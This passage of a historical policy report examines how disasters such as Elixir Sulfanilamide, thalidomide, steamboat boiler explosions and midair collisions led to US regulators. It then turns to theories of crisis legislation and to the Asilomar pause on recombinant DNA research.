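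The FDA could not legally spend money on lobbying, so it assembled an exhibit of products it could not stop. A reporter called it the American Chamber of Horrors. According to the FDA's history, the exhibits included Lash-Lure, an eyelash dye that had blinded some women, and Radithor, a radium tonic that killed people slowly. Ruth Lamb, an FDA official, wrote a book with the same title. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* credits the book with helping to win over the women's groups that defended the bill.

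Congress still took five years. Cavers gives several reasons:

- Food, drug and cosmetic companies were spread so widely that every member of the House had some in his district.
- Newspapers and magazines depended on their advertising. Magazines had campaigned hard for the 1906 Act, but in the 1930s most were silent or hostile.
- Roosevelt approved of the bill but never made it a priority. Some of the consumer advocates who should have supported it decided that the first round of compromises had ruined it.

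Individual industries had their own objections. Makers of proprietary medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a product in many places at once, which forced a company to defend itself in many courts. Senator Josiah Bailey of North Carolina, where Vick Chemical was based, led the effort with Senator Bennett Clark of Missouri, home of the company that made Listerine. In 1935 they won a Senate vote on the issue, 44 to 29. Apple growers wanted judges to be able to overrule the Department of Agriculture on how much lead and arsenic from insecticide could remain on fruit. The department had tightened the lead limit in 1933 and loosened it after the growers protested.

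The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already supervised advertising, did not want to share the job with the FDA. It lobbied so hard that the House majority leader, Sam Rayburn, complained about it during the debate. By June 1936 both chambers had passed versions of the bill that agreed on almost everything except advertising. On the last night of the session, the House rejected a compromise on that issue by 190 votes to 70. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, but the House did not act on it before the session ended.

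### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs that could cure streptococcal infections, and doctors had been giving it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, normally used as antifreeze. The final mixture was 72 percent diethylene glycol, and its flavourings included raspberry extract, saccharin and caramel (Akst, 2013, *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*). The company's laboratory checked its taste, smell and appearance, but nobody tested whether it was poisonous, because the law did not require it.

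Massengill sent out 633 shipments from early September. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the American Medical Association on 11 October, and its laboratory identified the solvent as the poison. The FDA learned of the deaths three days later from a doctor in New York. Massengill had already sent telegrams to more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors asking them to return the product. The telegrams did not mention that it could kill, and the FDA insisted on a second, blunter message.

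Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists then went looking for the bottles. Druggists had sold some without prescriptions to people whose names they did not know, and some prescription records gave little more than "Betty Jane, 9 months old". One salesman in Texas revealed where his stock had gone only after state authorities jailed him. A doctor in South Carolina told an inspector that none of his patients had died, but the inspector asked around town and found that four had. He recovered one bottle from a grave, where the dead man's family had left his medicines, as was the custom.

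The inspectors and their helpers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The legal basis for the operation was that the label was false, because an elixir by convention contained alcohol and this one had none. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", the FDA would have had no case. Campbell complained that his agency had to proceed on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding".

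Cavers, writing soon afterwards, put the deaths at 73 at least and possibly more than 90. Wax (1995), in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, gives 105, which Akst breaks down into 71 adults and 34 children. Even the lowest figure meets the threshold for a catastrophe. Akst also reports that the recall saved as many as 4,000 lives, which is close to the number who would have died if the recovered gallons had killed at the same rate as the six that people drank. The true figure was probably lower, because radio and newspapers were already warning doctors.

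Samuel Massengill, the owner, expressed regret but denied any responsibility. Watkins killed himself.

### What the deaths changed

According to the FDA's history, a public outcry pushed the bill through Congress and changed its drug provisions. Carpenter and Sin write in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) that scholars often tell a general version of this story, in which a dramatic event shows the harm an unregulated market can do, the public gets angry, and politicians respond with a law. They took the 1938 Act as their case.

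Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, argues that American drug policy was mainly the work of the FDA and its allies in Congress, rather than a product of catastrophe itself, according to a summary in the magazine Asterisk. They had wanted more authority for some time, and they shaped how people understood the crisis. The elixir deaths had received fairly limited news coverage. Carpenter's history of the agency, *Reputation and Power*, develops the argument. It persuaded Reason's reviewer, a critic of the FDA, that the agency's officials had repeatedly exploited such opportunities to expand their influence.

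Cavers's account supports much of this. The campaign for a new law was four years old when the first patient died, and he says there was seldom any reason to doubt that some law would pass. He also found little sign that the public was aroused. In five years, the *New York Times* ran only one front-page story on the bill that he could find, about a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the Act became law, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill.

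The deaths did not help the FDA much in its other fights either. The House again did nothing about the bill in that autumn's special session, which met within weeks of the deaths. In early 1938 Congress gave the FTC sole authority over most food and drug advertising, so the FDA lost the issue it had fought over longest. In June the House passed the apple growers' amendment, although the agriculture secretary, Henry Wallace, had warned that passing no new law would be better than passing one that contained it. Only a last-minute compromise between the two chambers made the provision tolerable.

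The main obstacle to the bill had been a dispute over advertising, which killed it in 1936. The Senate cleared the FTC's advertising law on 14 March 1938, and a month later the House committee sent the food and drug bill to the floor. The deaths may have made members less willing to let the bill die again, but the end of the advertising dispute is another explanation for its timing.

Cavers otherwise gives the deaths little credit, but he says the tragedy was "directly responsible" for the clause on new drugs. He adds that the disaster might well have happened even if Congress had passed the 1933 bill on time. The FDA would have had a proper legal ground for seizing the elixir, but it would still have seized it only after people had taken it. Cavers helped draft that bill, so his admission of this weakness makes his account more believable. Carpenter is probably right that FDA officials already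 wanted the power to approve drugs before the 1937 disaster, but they had not put it in the bill.

The officials then made the case for it well. Both houses asked Wallace for a report on the deaths, which his department wrote. A Tulsa mother had written to Roosevelt about the death of her daughter Joan. According to *Drugs that will take little lives*, published by MDDUS, a British organisation that provides legal cover to doctors, Wallace printed her letter with a photograph of the child. He presented the deaths as avoidable and as proof that the law had to change. Copeland introduced a separate new-drug bill during the special session, and the Senate passed it the following May without debate. The House committee added a fuller version, from Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky, to the main bill. Copeland died, exhausted, four days after Congress finished work on the Act, and Roosevelt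 signed it on 25 June 1938.

### How approval before sale worked

The new clause applied to any drug that qualified experts did not generally recognise as safe for its labelled use. The test covered a drug's whole composition, so an old medicine in a new solvent could count as new. Drugs already covered by the 1906 Act could stay on sale without review, as long as their makers did not change the claimed uses.

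A company that wanted to sell a new drug first had to apply to the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then contained the FDA. It had to send full reports of its safety tests, a list of ingredients, the exact composition, a description of how it would make the drug, samples, and the proposed labels. Officials could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate, the results failed to show that the drug was safe, the manufacturing methods were poor, or there was too little information to decide. The company could appeal to a court, but the court had to accept the government's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them.

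Under the 1906 Act, officials had to prove in court that a product broke the law, usually after people had bought it. The 1938 Act required companies to show that a new medicine was safe before selling it. A few animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed that Massengill's solvent was poisonous.

The clause had two weaknesses. First, an application took effect automatically after 60 days if officials did nothing, though they could extend the period to 180. Copeland's version had required the seller to hold a government finding that the drug was "not unsafe", so the enacted version gave less protection if an official was overworked or timid. Second, Congress let the Secretary exempt drugs that qualified experts were using for experiments, and set few limits on what counted as an experiment.

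The clause took effect the day Roosevelt signed the law, while most of the Act waited a year. That makes 1938 the power date for drugs in general, 32 years after the founding date of 1906. The first catastrophe came between the two, and it may have been Jamaica ginger rather than the elixir. Many people drank this medicine for its alcohol during Prohibition, and in 1930 a contaminated batch paralysed people across the South and Midwest, with estimates running to tens of thousands. Congress passed no new drug law that year or the next, so a catastrophe on its own was not enough. In 1937 there was also a bill close to passing, an agency that knew what it wanted, and a failure that anyone could understand.

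### Thalidomide

The 1962 amendments began as an inquiry into prices. In December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on why medicines cost so much. He thought companies were charging high prices for new products that were no better than old ones. His 1961 bill would have required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to license their patents to competitors after three years. By the summer of 1962 his opponents in the Senate had removed most of the provisions he cared about.

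The German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. By the usual estimate, it damaged about 10,000 children worldwide, many of them born with severely shortened arms or legs. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States, and the FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier.

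Kelsey worked under the 1938 clause, with its 60-day deadline. She stopped the application from taking effect by telling Merrell that its safety data were incomplete, and she did this again each time the company sent more. She then saw a British doctor's report that long-term users were suffering nerve damage. By the spring of 1961 she was also asking for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell complained to her superiors. In November German doctors linked the drug to the birth defects and Grünenthal withdrew it. Merrell gave up its application the following March.

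The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, objects to the usual account because nobody, including Merrell, knew about the birth defects when the company applied, and the FDA learned of them when the public did. That is true, and it is the best argument for the 1938 rule, which required the company to show that the drug was safe. Merrell couldn't, so Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market without knowing that it harmed foetuses.

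The Cato Institute also points out that the FDA kept thalidomide out under the older rules, before Congress demanded more testing. Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped the drug anyway, since it was an effective sedative. The objection is weaker against the 1962 law's rules on experimental drugs. Merrell had used the exemption for experiments to send about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors, who gave them to some 20,000 patients, often without telling them that the drug was experimental. The FDA later counted 17 American children with thalidomide deformities. Some of their mothers had received the drug in this supposed trial, and the others had obtained it abroad.

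Seventeen serious injuries are well short of the threshold, so the American case was a near miss alongside a catastrophe abroad. The public heard about it in July 1962, when the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on its front page. Congress revived Kefauver's bill within weeks, and President Kennedy signed it in October. The final law left out the patent provisions and did nothing about prices. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to get the consent of people in trials, with some exceptions. The FDA had to approve each drug explicitly, so companies could no longer treat its silence as permission. Congress also gave the agency control of prescription-drug advertising, which the FTC had held since 1938.

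In the United States, the agency came first and gained its decisive powers after deaths, though by 1962 most of the victims were foreign. Britain had no public body that could keep an untested medicine off the market when thalidomide was sold there, and hundreds of British children were born with injuries from the drug. The government set up a committee to review new drugs in 1963, at first on a voluntary basis, and Parliament made licences compulsory in the Medicines Act of 1968.

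Canada's experience suggests that the law alone did not save American children. Canada had required companies to submit safety data on new drugs since 1951, and Merrell applied there for the same drug at about the same time. Canadian officials cleared it in November 1960, and more than 100 Canadian children were born with injuries.

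## How does a disaster turn into a regulator?

The elixir deaths of 1937 led to a drug law partly because a bill was already pending, while the Jamaica ginger poisonings of 1930 led to none. The histories of steamboats and airliners show what else is needed for a disaster to produce a regulator, because Congress legislated on both more than once, with very different results.

### Boilers and the Constitution

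Robert Fulton's steamboat began running between New York and Albany in 1807. Ten years later Philadelphia's city council opened the first investigation of a boiler explosion, but no regulation followed, according to Voulgaris's *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*. Boats on the Mississippi and Ohio mostly used high-pressure engines, which were crude but suited a region with plenty of fuel and few skilled mechanics. When a boiler burst, it scalded people or threw them into the river. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites the historian Louis Hunter's estimate that explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848.

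Congress reacted to individual disasters and then lost interest. In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. A member of the House introduced a bill to look into banning high-pressure boilers, but it died soon after leaving committee. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60, enough to count as a catastrophe in this report. The House told the Treasury Secretary to investigate, and he paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts, to run experiments. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research.

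The Institute's team worked from 1831 to 1836 and blew up test boilers in a quarry outside the city. The team disproved the common belief that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. It also found that pumping cold water into a hot, nearly empty boiler lowered the pressure, and that adding more water lowered it further, contrary to the theory that the water flashed into steam and burst the boiler. Few people on the rivers knew of the report, which the Institute published in its own journal and in only 500 separate copies.

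A bill of 1832 would have paid for federal inspections of steamboats and forbidden crews to build up steam at a dock without enough water in the boiler, but it failed. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a paper by a Harvard law student, says the obstacles included opposition from boat owners and disagreement about the causes of accidents, but ranks doubts about federal power as the most serious. A Senate committee wrote in 1832 that the choice between sail and steam, or between high and low pressure, was a question with which Congress had "nothing to do". President Andrew Jackson disagreed, and in 1833 he blamed most accidents on criminal negligence by crews and asked Congress for laws to prevent accidents and punish negligence.

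Members of Congress travelled by steamboat too, and between 1831 and 1838 explosions killed three congressmen and a senator. Charleston ordered inspections after the steamer *Home* sank in 1837, killing 95 passengers, but a city could do little about boats that spent most of their time elsewhere.

Early in 1838 the Senate passed a steamboat safety bill at President Martin Van Buren's urging. On 21 April the steamboat *Oronoko* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 100 people. Four days later the steamboat *Moselle* exploded in front of onlookers just after leaving Cincinnati, throwing bodies onto nearby roofs. Voulgaris counts 136 dead and Langlois and colleagues 151. The House then passed the bill, and the first federal safety law for a private industry took effect on 7 July.

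The Act was a poor law. Federal judges appointed inspectors to examine each boiler twice a year, but the Act gave them no criteria for passing or failing one. Inspectors' only income was the five dollars a boat's owner paid for each inspection, so many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn almost nothing about whether a boiler would hold just by looking at it. The Act also made an explosion evidence of negligence in a lawsuit, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

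### The Act that worked

Congress replaced the system in 1852. The encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports seven explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the new law. That death toll is uncertain, because Voulgaris also gives a figure of more than 700 but for the whole period from 1847 to 1852. The mileage and death rates in Langlois and colleagues imply about 390 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in 1851 and 1852 combined, so the encyclopedia's figure can only be right if most of the deaths happened on other waters. On any of these estimates, many people died while a federal inspection system was in place.

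Two other things had changed since 1838. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, published a new report on boiler explosions with long extracts from the Franklin Institute's findings, and printed 10,000 copies. Western boat owners also now wanted a new law. They wanted the government to pay for inspections and pushed for federal licences for engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing shifted some training costs onto the government and the engineers, and stopped owners from undercutting each other by hiring unqualified men. East-coast owners still tended to oppose the bill.

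The 1852 Act required inspectors to test every boiler once a year by filling it with water and pumping it to one and a half times its working pressure. A weak boiler would leak or crack rather than explode, because cold water under pressure stores far less energy than steam. The Act capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch. It also required safety valves, one of them in a locked case to keep the crew from tampering with it. Inspectors could license engineers and pilots and order changes to a boat at any time.

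The 1838 Act required a certificate before a boat could carry passengers, so preventive power formally began then. But inspectors had no standard to apply and needed to please boat owners, so they could prevent very little, and 1852 is the better starting date. Either way, the regulator came after the first catastrophe.

The new service covered only passenger boats, and nobody was in charge of its nine supervising inspectors. A Treasury agent called it "a body with nine heads". In April 1865 the *Sultana*, certified for 376 people, left Vicksburg with more than 2,000 aboard, many of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prisons. The captain had not waited for all the repairs its boiler needed. The boat exploded near Memphis, killing at least 1,500 people. In 1871 Congress put one person in charge of the service and extended its authority to freight boats.

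### Was the river already getting safer?

Langlois and colleagues checked whether an unregulated industry had been failing, using newly compiled records of explosions, deaths and traffic on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. In 1825 there was about one explosion for every 13 million miles that passengers and crew travelled. By 1851, before the effective law, there was one for every 179 million. Boilermakers had gradually improved their designs, and ownership had become more concentrated, which probably gave owners more reason to supervise their crews.

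Deaths still rose, because traffic grew about 36-fold over the same period. The tables imply about 30 deaths in 1825 and 150 in 1851. A traveller's risk per mile was falling, but newspapers had more disasters to report. Hunter thought legislators responded to "the shock of individual disasters" rather than to any calculation of risk.

The researchers then used regression, a statistical method that separates the effect of one factor from others, to test whether explosions fell further after each law. They controlled for the downward trend, the average age of the fleet and how heavily the boats were loaded. The 1838 Act had no detectable effect. After 1852, explosions per mile were about 65 percent lower than the model otherwise predicted, and deaths about 83 percent lower. In a second test, the researchers projected the earlier trend forward. Explosions were 77 percent below the projection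 in 1853 but 42 percent below it in 1860, so the law seems to have brought forward improvements that the industry would partly have made anyway.

The finding calls for caution because several safety devices became common just before 1852, including a separate pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was docked, when most explosions happened. A smooth trend line could miss a sudden improvement of that kind. But the paper also tests false dates for the law, and the effect disappears at 1848 and 1850 and weakens at 1854 and 1856, which supports 1852. The paper is also a first draft with at least one arithmetic error. It reports a statistic of 5.3 for its test of a break in the pattern after 1852, but its inputs give about 3.9, which still passes.

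Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation, but they measured only the effects of regulation, so their evidence for it is stronger. The two are also hard to separate, because the 1852 rules on pressure and water supply depended on knowing why boilers burst.

### Who pays and who benefits

Steamboat boiler explosions had been killing people for more than thirty years before Congress passed an effective law in 1852. The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a general explanation for such delays in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which sorts regulations by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. A boiler law costs each owner enough money that owners organise against it. It makes each passenger's next trip only slightly safer, so passengers don't lobby for it. Wilson thought such laws pass only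 when a scandal or disaster rouses the public, or when a skilled politician or campaigner takes up the cause of people who have not organised themselves, and often both are needed.

Gould and Van Loo (2025) make a similar argument about financial crises. Members of Congress think about the next election, while rules against future harm impose costs now. The industry that bears those costs mobilises against the rules, and can easily argue that the harm is uncertain. Gould and Van Loo conclude that Congress tends to pass too little preventive law, and that a crisis can temporarily remove these obstacles.

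The steamboat laws fit this account, but the 1852 Act also spread part of the cost by making the federal government pay for inspections, and western owners became supporters. A legislator who wants a regulator can sometimes wait for public anger, but can also change who pays for the regulation.

### Airlines ask for a regulator

Commercial aviation had a regulator from the start, while steamboats went decades without one. The Air Commerce Act, which President Calvin Coolidge signed on 20 May 1926, made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, writing and enforcing air traffic rules, and building and running navigation aids. According to the FAA's *Brief History*, aviation leaders urged Congress to pass it because they believed the aeroplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal action on safety.

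By the definitions used here, aviation's founding and power dates are both 1926, before its first catastrophe. Fatal accidents were already routine, so regulation did follow harm, but the aircraft were too small for one crash to kill 50 people. The first American airliner crash to do so apparently came in 1947.

Wilson's scheme explains why the industry did not need a disaster. Airlines had to accept licences and inspections, but they stood to gain a great deal from the Act, including customers who trusted them and airways built at public expense. Taxpayers covered much of the cost but had little reason to object, so nobody had both concentrated costs and a strong wish to stop the law.

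Later changes were more closely linked to deaths, though they took years. In 1931 a crash killed everyone aboard an airliner, including Knute Rockne, the popular Notre Dame football coach, and the public called for stronger federal oversight. In 1935 another crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. In 1938 Congress moved aviation out of the Commerce Department into an independent Civil Aeronautics Authority, with a separate board to investigate accidents. President Franklin Roosevelt split the Authority in 1940. One part, the Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), went back to Commerce and ran air traffic control, while the Civil Aeronautics Board wrote the safety rules and investigated crashes.

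### Over the Grand Canyon

On 30 June 1956 a United Air Lines airliner and a Trans World Airlines airliner collided in clear air over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. It was the deadliest accident in American civil aviation up to that point. Both crews were flying by sight, as the rules allowed, without controllers keeping them apart.

Officials already knew the system was failing. Air traffic had more than doubled since the war, and there had been 65 midair collisions in the United States between 1950 and 1955, according to the FAA's (2022) chronology. Jets were about to enter service, but controllers still used much the same methods as in the 1930s, when airliners cruised at about 160 miles an hour. The military ran its own aviation systems, and the committee meant to coordinate them with civil aviation spent much of its time arguing.

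The Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower* shows that the government was already examining aviation policy before the crash. In January 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, who chaired Eisenhower's committee on government organisation, complained that nobody had properly studied the country's future air transport problems. That December a group of outside experts recommended a larger study. In February 1956 Eisenhower gave the job to Edward Curtis, a retired general, who was four months into it when the airliners collided.

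After the crash, Curtis issued an interim report early, in April 1957, proposing a temporary board to develop a traffic control system that civil and military aircraft could share. The Cabinet approved the proposal in two days. His final report, in May, warned of "a crisis in the making" and proposed an independent Federal Aviation Agency. By August, Congress had passed his draft bill for the board almost word for word. The law also said that Congress wanted a plan for the independent agency by 15 January 1959. In November, the board of the airlines' trade association endorsed creating the agency.

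On 21 April 1958, an Air Force fighter hit a United airliner near Las Vegas, killing 49 people. On 20 May, a military training jet hit another airliner over Maryland, killing 12. The next day, the chairmen of the relevant House and Senate committees introduced bills to create the Federal Aviation Agency. Both chambers passed the legislation by voice vote, and Eisenhower signed it on 23 August, three months after its introduction.

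*Air Law*, a note on the Act in the Michigan Law Review, held that it took several major air tragedies to awaken Congress and the nation. The sequence of events supports a weaker claim, because Congress had already asked for the agency and the administration planned to submit a bill in January 1959. The 1958 collisions probably brought the law forward by about a year. The Grand Canyon crash may have mattered more, because it turned a long-range study into an urgent one. Congress also raised the CAA's budget for airway facilities from $16 million to $75 million for the fiscal year that began the day after the crash, though officials may have planned part of that increase earlier.

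The new agency was largely a reorganisation, since the government had already been licensing pilots and certifying aircraft for 32 years. But it did solve a problem of divided authority. In December 1957 the CAA had taken charge of all airspace above 24,000 feet, yet it could guarantee separation only between pilots who filed instrument flight plans. Military and private pilots could still fly by sight through the same airspace in good weather, and only the Civil Aeronautics Board could change that rule. The 1958 Act made one administrator responsible for both writing the rules and controlling traffic.

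### Windows and the people who use them

The best-known theory of such episodes comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy and published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984. He described three largely independent streams that usually stay apart: problems that officials have noticed, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, the public mood and who holds office. A policy window opens when a problem gets attention while the politics are favourable. Someone who already has a proposal, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, can then present it as a solution to the problem.

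Kingdon used the term focusing event loosely for the push that often opens the window, which could be a disaster, a symbol that catches on or a policymaker's own experience. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) argues for limiting the term to disasters and similar events that happen at a known place and time. Birkland's definition requires the event to be rare and harmful, to affect a particular community, and to become known to officials and the public at the same moment. The *Moselle* and the Grand Canyon collision both meet this definition, but the gradual rise in midair collisions does not, although it was the better evidence of a problem.

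A focusing event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, Birkland writes, but events "do not by themselves create new politics and policies". The *Moselle* disaster broke a deadlock in the House, and the 1958 collisions sped up a plan already under way. Birkland concedes that nobody can tell how much an event has focused attention until its effects appear, so he calls a new disaster only a potential focusing event. The theory therefore explains past laws much better than it predicts new ones.

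It also does little to explain why nothing changes for long periods. For that, Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) points to a theory by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who argue that a small set of people and institutions often controls both how everyone defines an issue and which bodies may deal with it. In 1832 the Senate committee treated boiler design as a matter for engineers, not Congress, and as long as that view held, people saw explosions as misfortunes rather than failures of government.

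Four things were present, in varying degrees, when disasters led to laws in the cases told so far:

| Law | Ready proposal | Visible harm | Agreed culprit | Sponsor | What Congress created |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 | Bill already through the Senate | *Oronoko* and *Moselle* | None; crews or machinery | President Van Buren | Inspection without standards |
| Steamboats, 1852 | Long-discussed reforms of the 1838 Act | Repeated explosions | Weak boilers, low water, bad inspections | Supporters in both parties, backed by western owners | Pressure tests and licences |
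| Drugs, 1938 | Bill pending since 1933 | Elixir Sulfanilamide | A solvent nobody had tested | Senator Copeland and the FDA | Safety review before sale |
| Aviation, 1958 | Curtis's final report | Three midair collisions | Traffic that nobody kept apart | Senator Monroney and Quesada | One agency for all airspace |

The sponsors did much of their work between disasters. Senator Mike Monroney of Oklahoma and Elwood Quesada, the retired general who had succeeded Curtis as Eisenhower's adviser, were already working together on aviation law before the 1958 collisions, according to Time's *The Bird Watcher*. Quesada also had to manage the departments of Commerce and Defense, which stood to lose more than the airlines because they had to give up authority. Eisenhower met both departments on 3 June to make sure they agreed, and three days later their representatives spoke in favor of the plan in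 Cabinet.

The culprit column best explains the difference between the two steamboat laws. By 1838 hundreds of people had died, and Congress had a bill that the president wanted, but legislators still argued over whether to blame the engines or the men who ran them. Some wanted to ban high-pressure engines. The compromise required inspectors to examine boilers but didn't tell them what to look for. By 1852 more people understood what made boilers fail, and the law could specify a test. These are only four laws, all of which passed, so they cannot show how often the same conditions led to no law.

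Birkland writes that after each event, reformers try to act while the window for reform is open, and opponents try to delay them until the public starts to think about what the remedy will cost. Reformers who start drafting a proposal only after the disaster give opponents most of the time they need.

### Do crises make bad laws?

If regulators come out of disasters, their quality depends on what legislators can do in a hurry. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks they can't do much, at least in finance. She opens *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* by complaining that Congress has responded to recent crises "reflexively", vastly expanding regulation with little apparent thought for the consequences.

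The abstract of *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* sets out her argument, which she calls the Iron Law of financial regulation. Congress passes major financial laws only in crises, when it knows least about what went wrong, so it adopts ready-made solutions that may not fit the problem. Markets then change, so mistakes are certain. Because American checks and balances make any law hard to amend, the mistakes stay, and regulation grows with each crisis and rarely shrinks. Other critics call the results "bubble laws" and blame the temporary outrage of voters, as *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) recounts.

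According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018), Romano would give crisis laws, and the regulations written under them, an expiry date (a sunset clause) and an automatic review. *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (2021), which she wrote with the ecologist Simon Levin, develops the idea further, arguing that rules for a system that keeps adapting need a way to adapt too.

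The main comparative study of the question, *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), covers responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in industrialised democracies. It finds that governments respond in very different ways. Some disguise inaction with cosmetic changes, while others tighten standards, reorganise agencies or demand more disclosure. This range is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments always overreact in haste. Marc Eisner's chapter treats American oil-spill policy from the Santa Barbara spill of 1969 to the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 as a case of learning, in which people had already thought about the first disaster by the time the second happened.

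In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, a conference presentation of the project's model, the historian Balleisen (2014) listed factors that separate significant reforms from cosmetic ones. The first is how much work a government had already put into reforms that opponents had blocked. The others include the severity of the harm, clear villains and victims, and repeated crises. Romano sees a solution that predates the crisis as a sign of poor fit, while Balleisen thinks earlier work makes serious reform possible. Both can be right, depending on whether the proposal was designed for the problem that the crisis exposed.

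They also measure speed differently. Romano focuses mostly on the moment when Congress votes. Balleisen counts the whole process, including the rules that agencies write afterwards, and says it often takes a decade or more. His example is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, including the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which left much of the detail to regulators. A slow process gives officials time to learn, but it also gives the industry time to weaken the rules.

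The four laws in the table partly support Romano. The 1838 steamboat Act closely matches her description. Congress passed it within three months of the *Moselle* explosion, without knowing why boilers burst, and took fourteen years to fix the law. But the Act failed by doing too little, whereas Romano worries about overregulation. The 1958 aviation Act also passed in three months, but it was based on three years of study. The new-drug clause of 1938 was prepared more quickly, yet it later helped keep thalidomide off the American market. How fast Congress votes seems to matter less than whether someone already understood the problem.

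These cases may make crisis legislation look better than it is. Boilers are easier to regulate than banks, because banks look for ways around new rules and economists can argue for years about what caused a crash. Romano limits her claim to finance, where it is strongest. *Policy Shock* starts from crises, so it cannot show whether laws passed in calm times are any better, and there is no agreed measure of a law's quality that would settle the question.

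Balleisen agrees with Romano that governments need to review the laws they pass in a crisis, and he suggests permanent, independent bodies to investigate accidents, like the US National Transportation Safety Board or the Dutch Safety Board. Putting expiry dates on laws is riskier. An expiry date might have made Congress repair the 1838 Act sooner, but it would also have given boat owners a chance to let the law lapse, as the federal coal-mine standards of 1947 did after a year.

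## Which regulators were created before any disaster in their field?

The US government began regulating aviation in 1926 and nuclear power in 1954, before either had its first catastrophe. But fliers were already dying in small crashes, and nuclear engineering had developed from the atomic bomb program. Genetic engineering, human embryo research and private spaceflight had no such history when governments began to control them.

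Of the three, only British embryo research got a regulator with full legal power over its field. The American controls on genetic engineering applied only to scientists who took government money. The American spaceflight office can refuse a launch that endangers people on the ground, but Congress has barred it from making most rules to protect the people on board.

### Genetic engineering: a pause without a law

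In the early 1970s biochemists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and give laboratory workers cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

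In June 1973 researchers at a Gordon Conference, a small annual scientific meeting, heard that the technique now worked with *E. coli*, and stayed for an extra session on its risks. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, then wrote to the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and its medical counterpart, warning that the new molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public", according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*.

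The academy turned to Berg, who gathered a committee in April 1974. In July it published an appeal in *Science* and *Nature*, asking researchers everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other used DNA from animal tumour viruses. The committee also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines. It conceded that it was acting on possible risks, with little data on actual ones. Time's *Doomsday* found no precedent for such self-policing since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use.

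Researchers seem to have kept to the pause, although no law required it. Few labs could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and most of the American laboratories depended on NIH grants.

In February 1975 Berg brought 134 scientists, by Time's count, to the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast to decide whether the pause should end. The organisers' statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), noted that the technique had no practical applications yet, though they expected significant ones. The participants agreed that most experiments could resume if precautions matched the estimated risk, but wanted a few to stay off limits. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, which relied on bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

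The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda, and a voluntary pause could restrain only people who chose to follow it. The Soviet Union was by then secretly starting a weapons programme that would use the same techniques.

### The NIH guidelines

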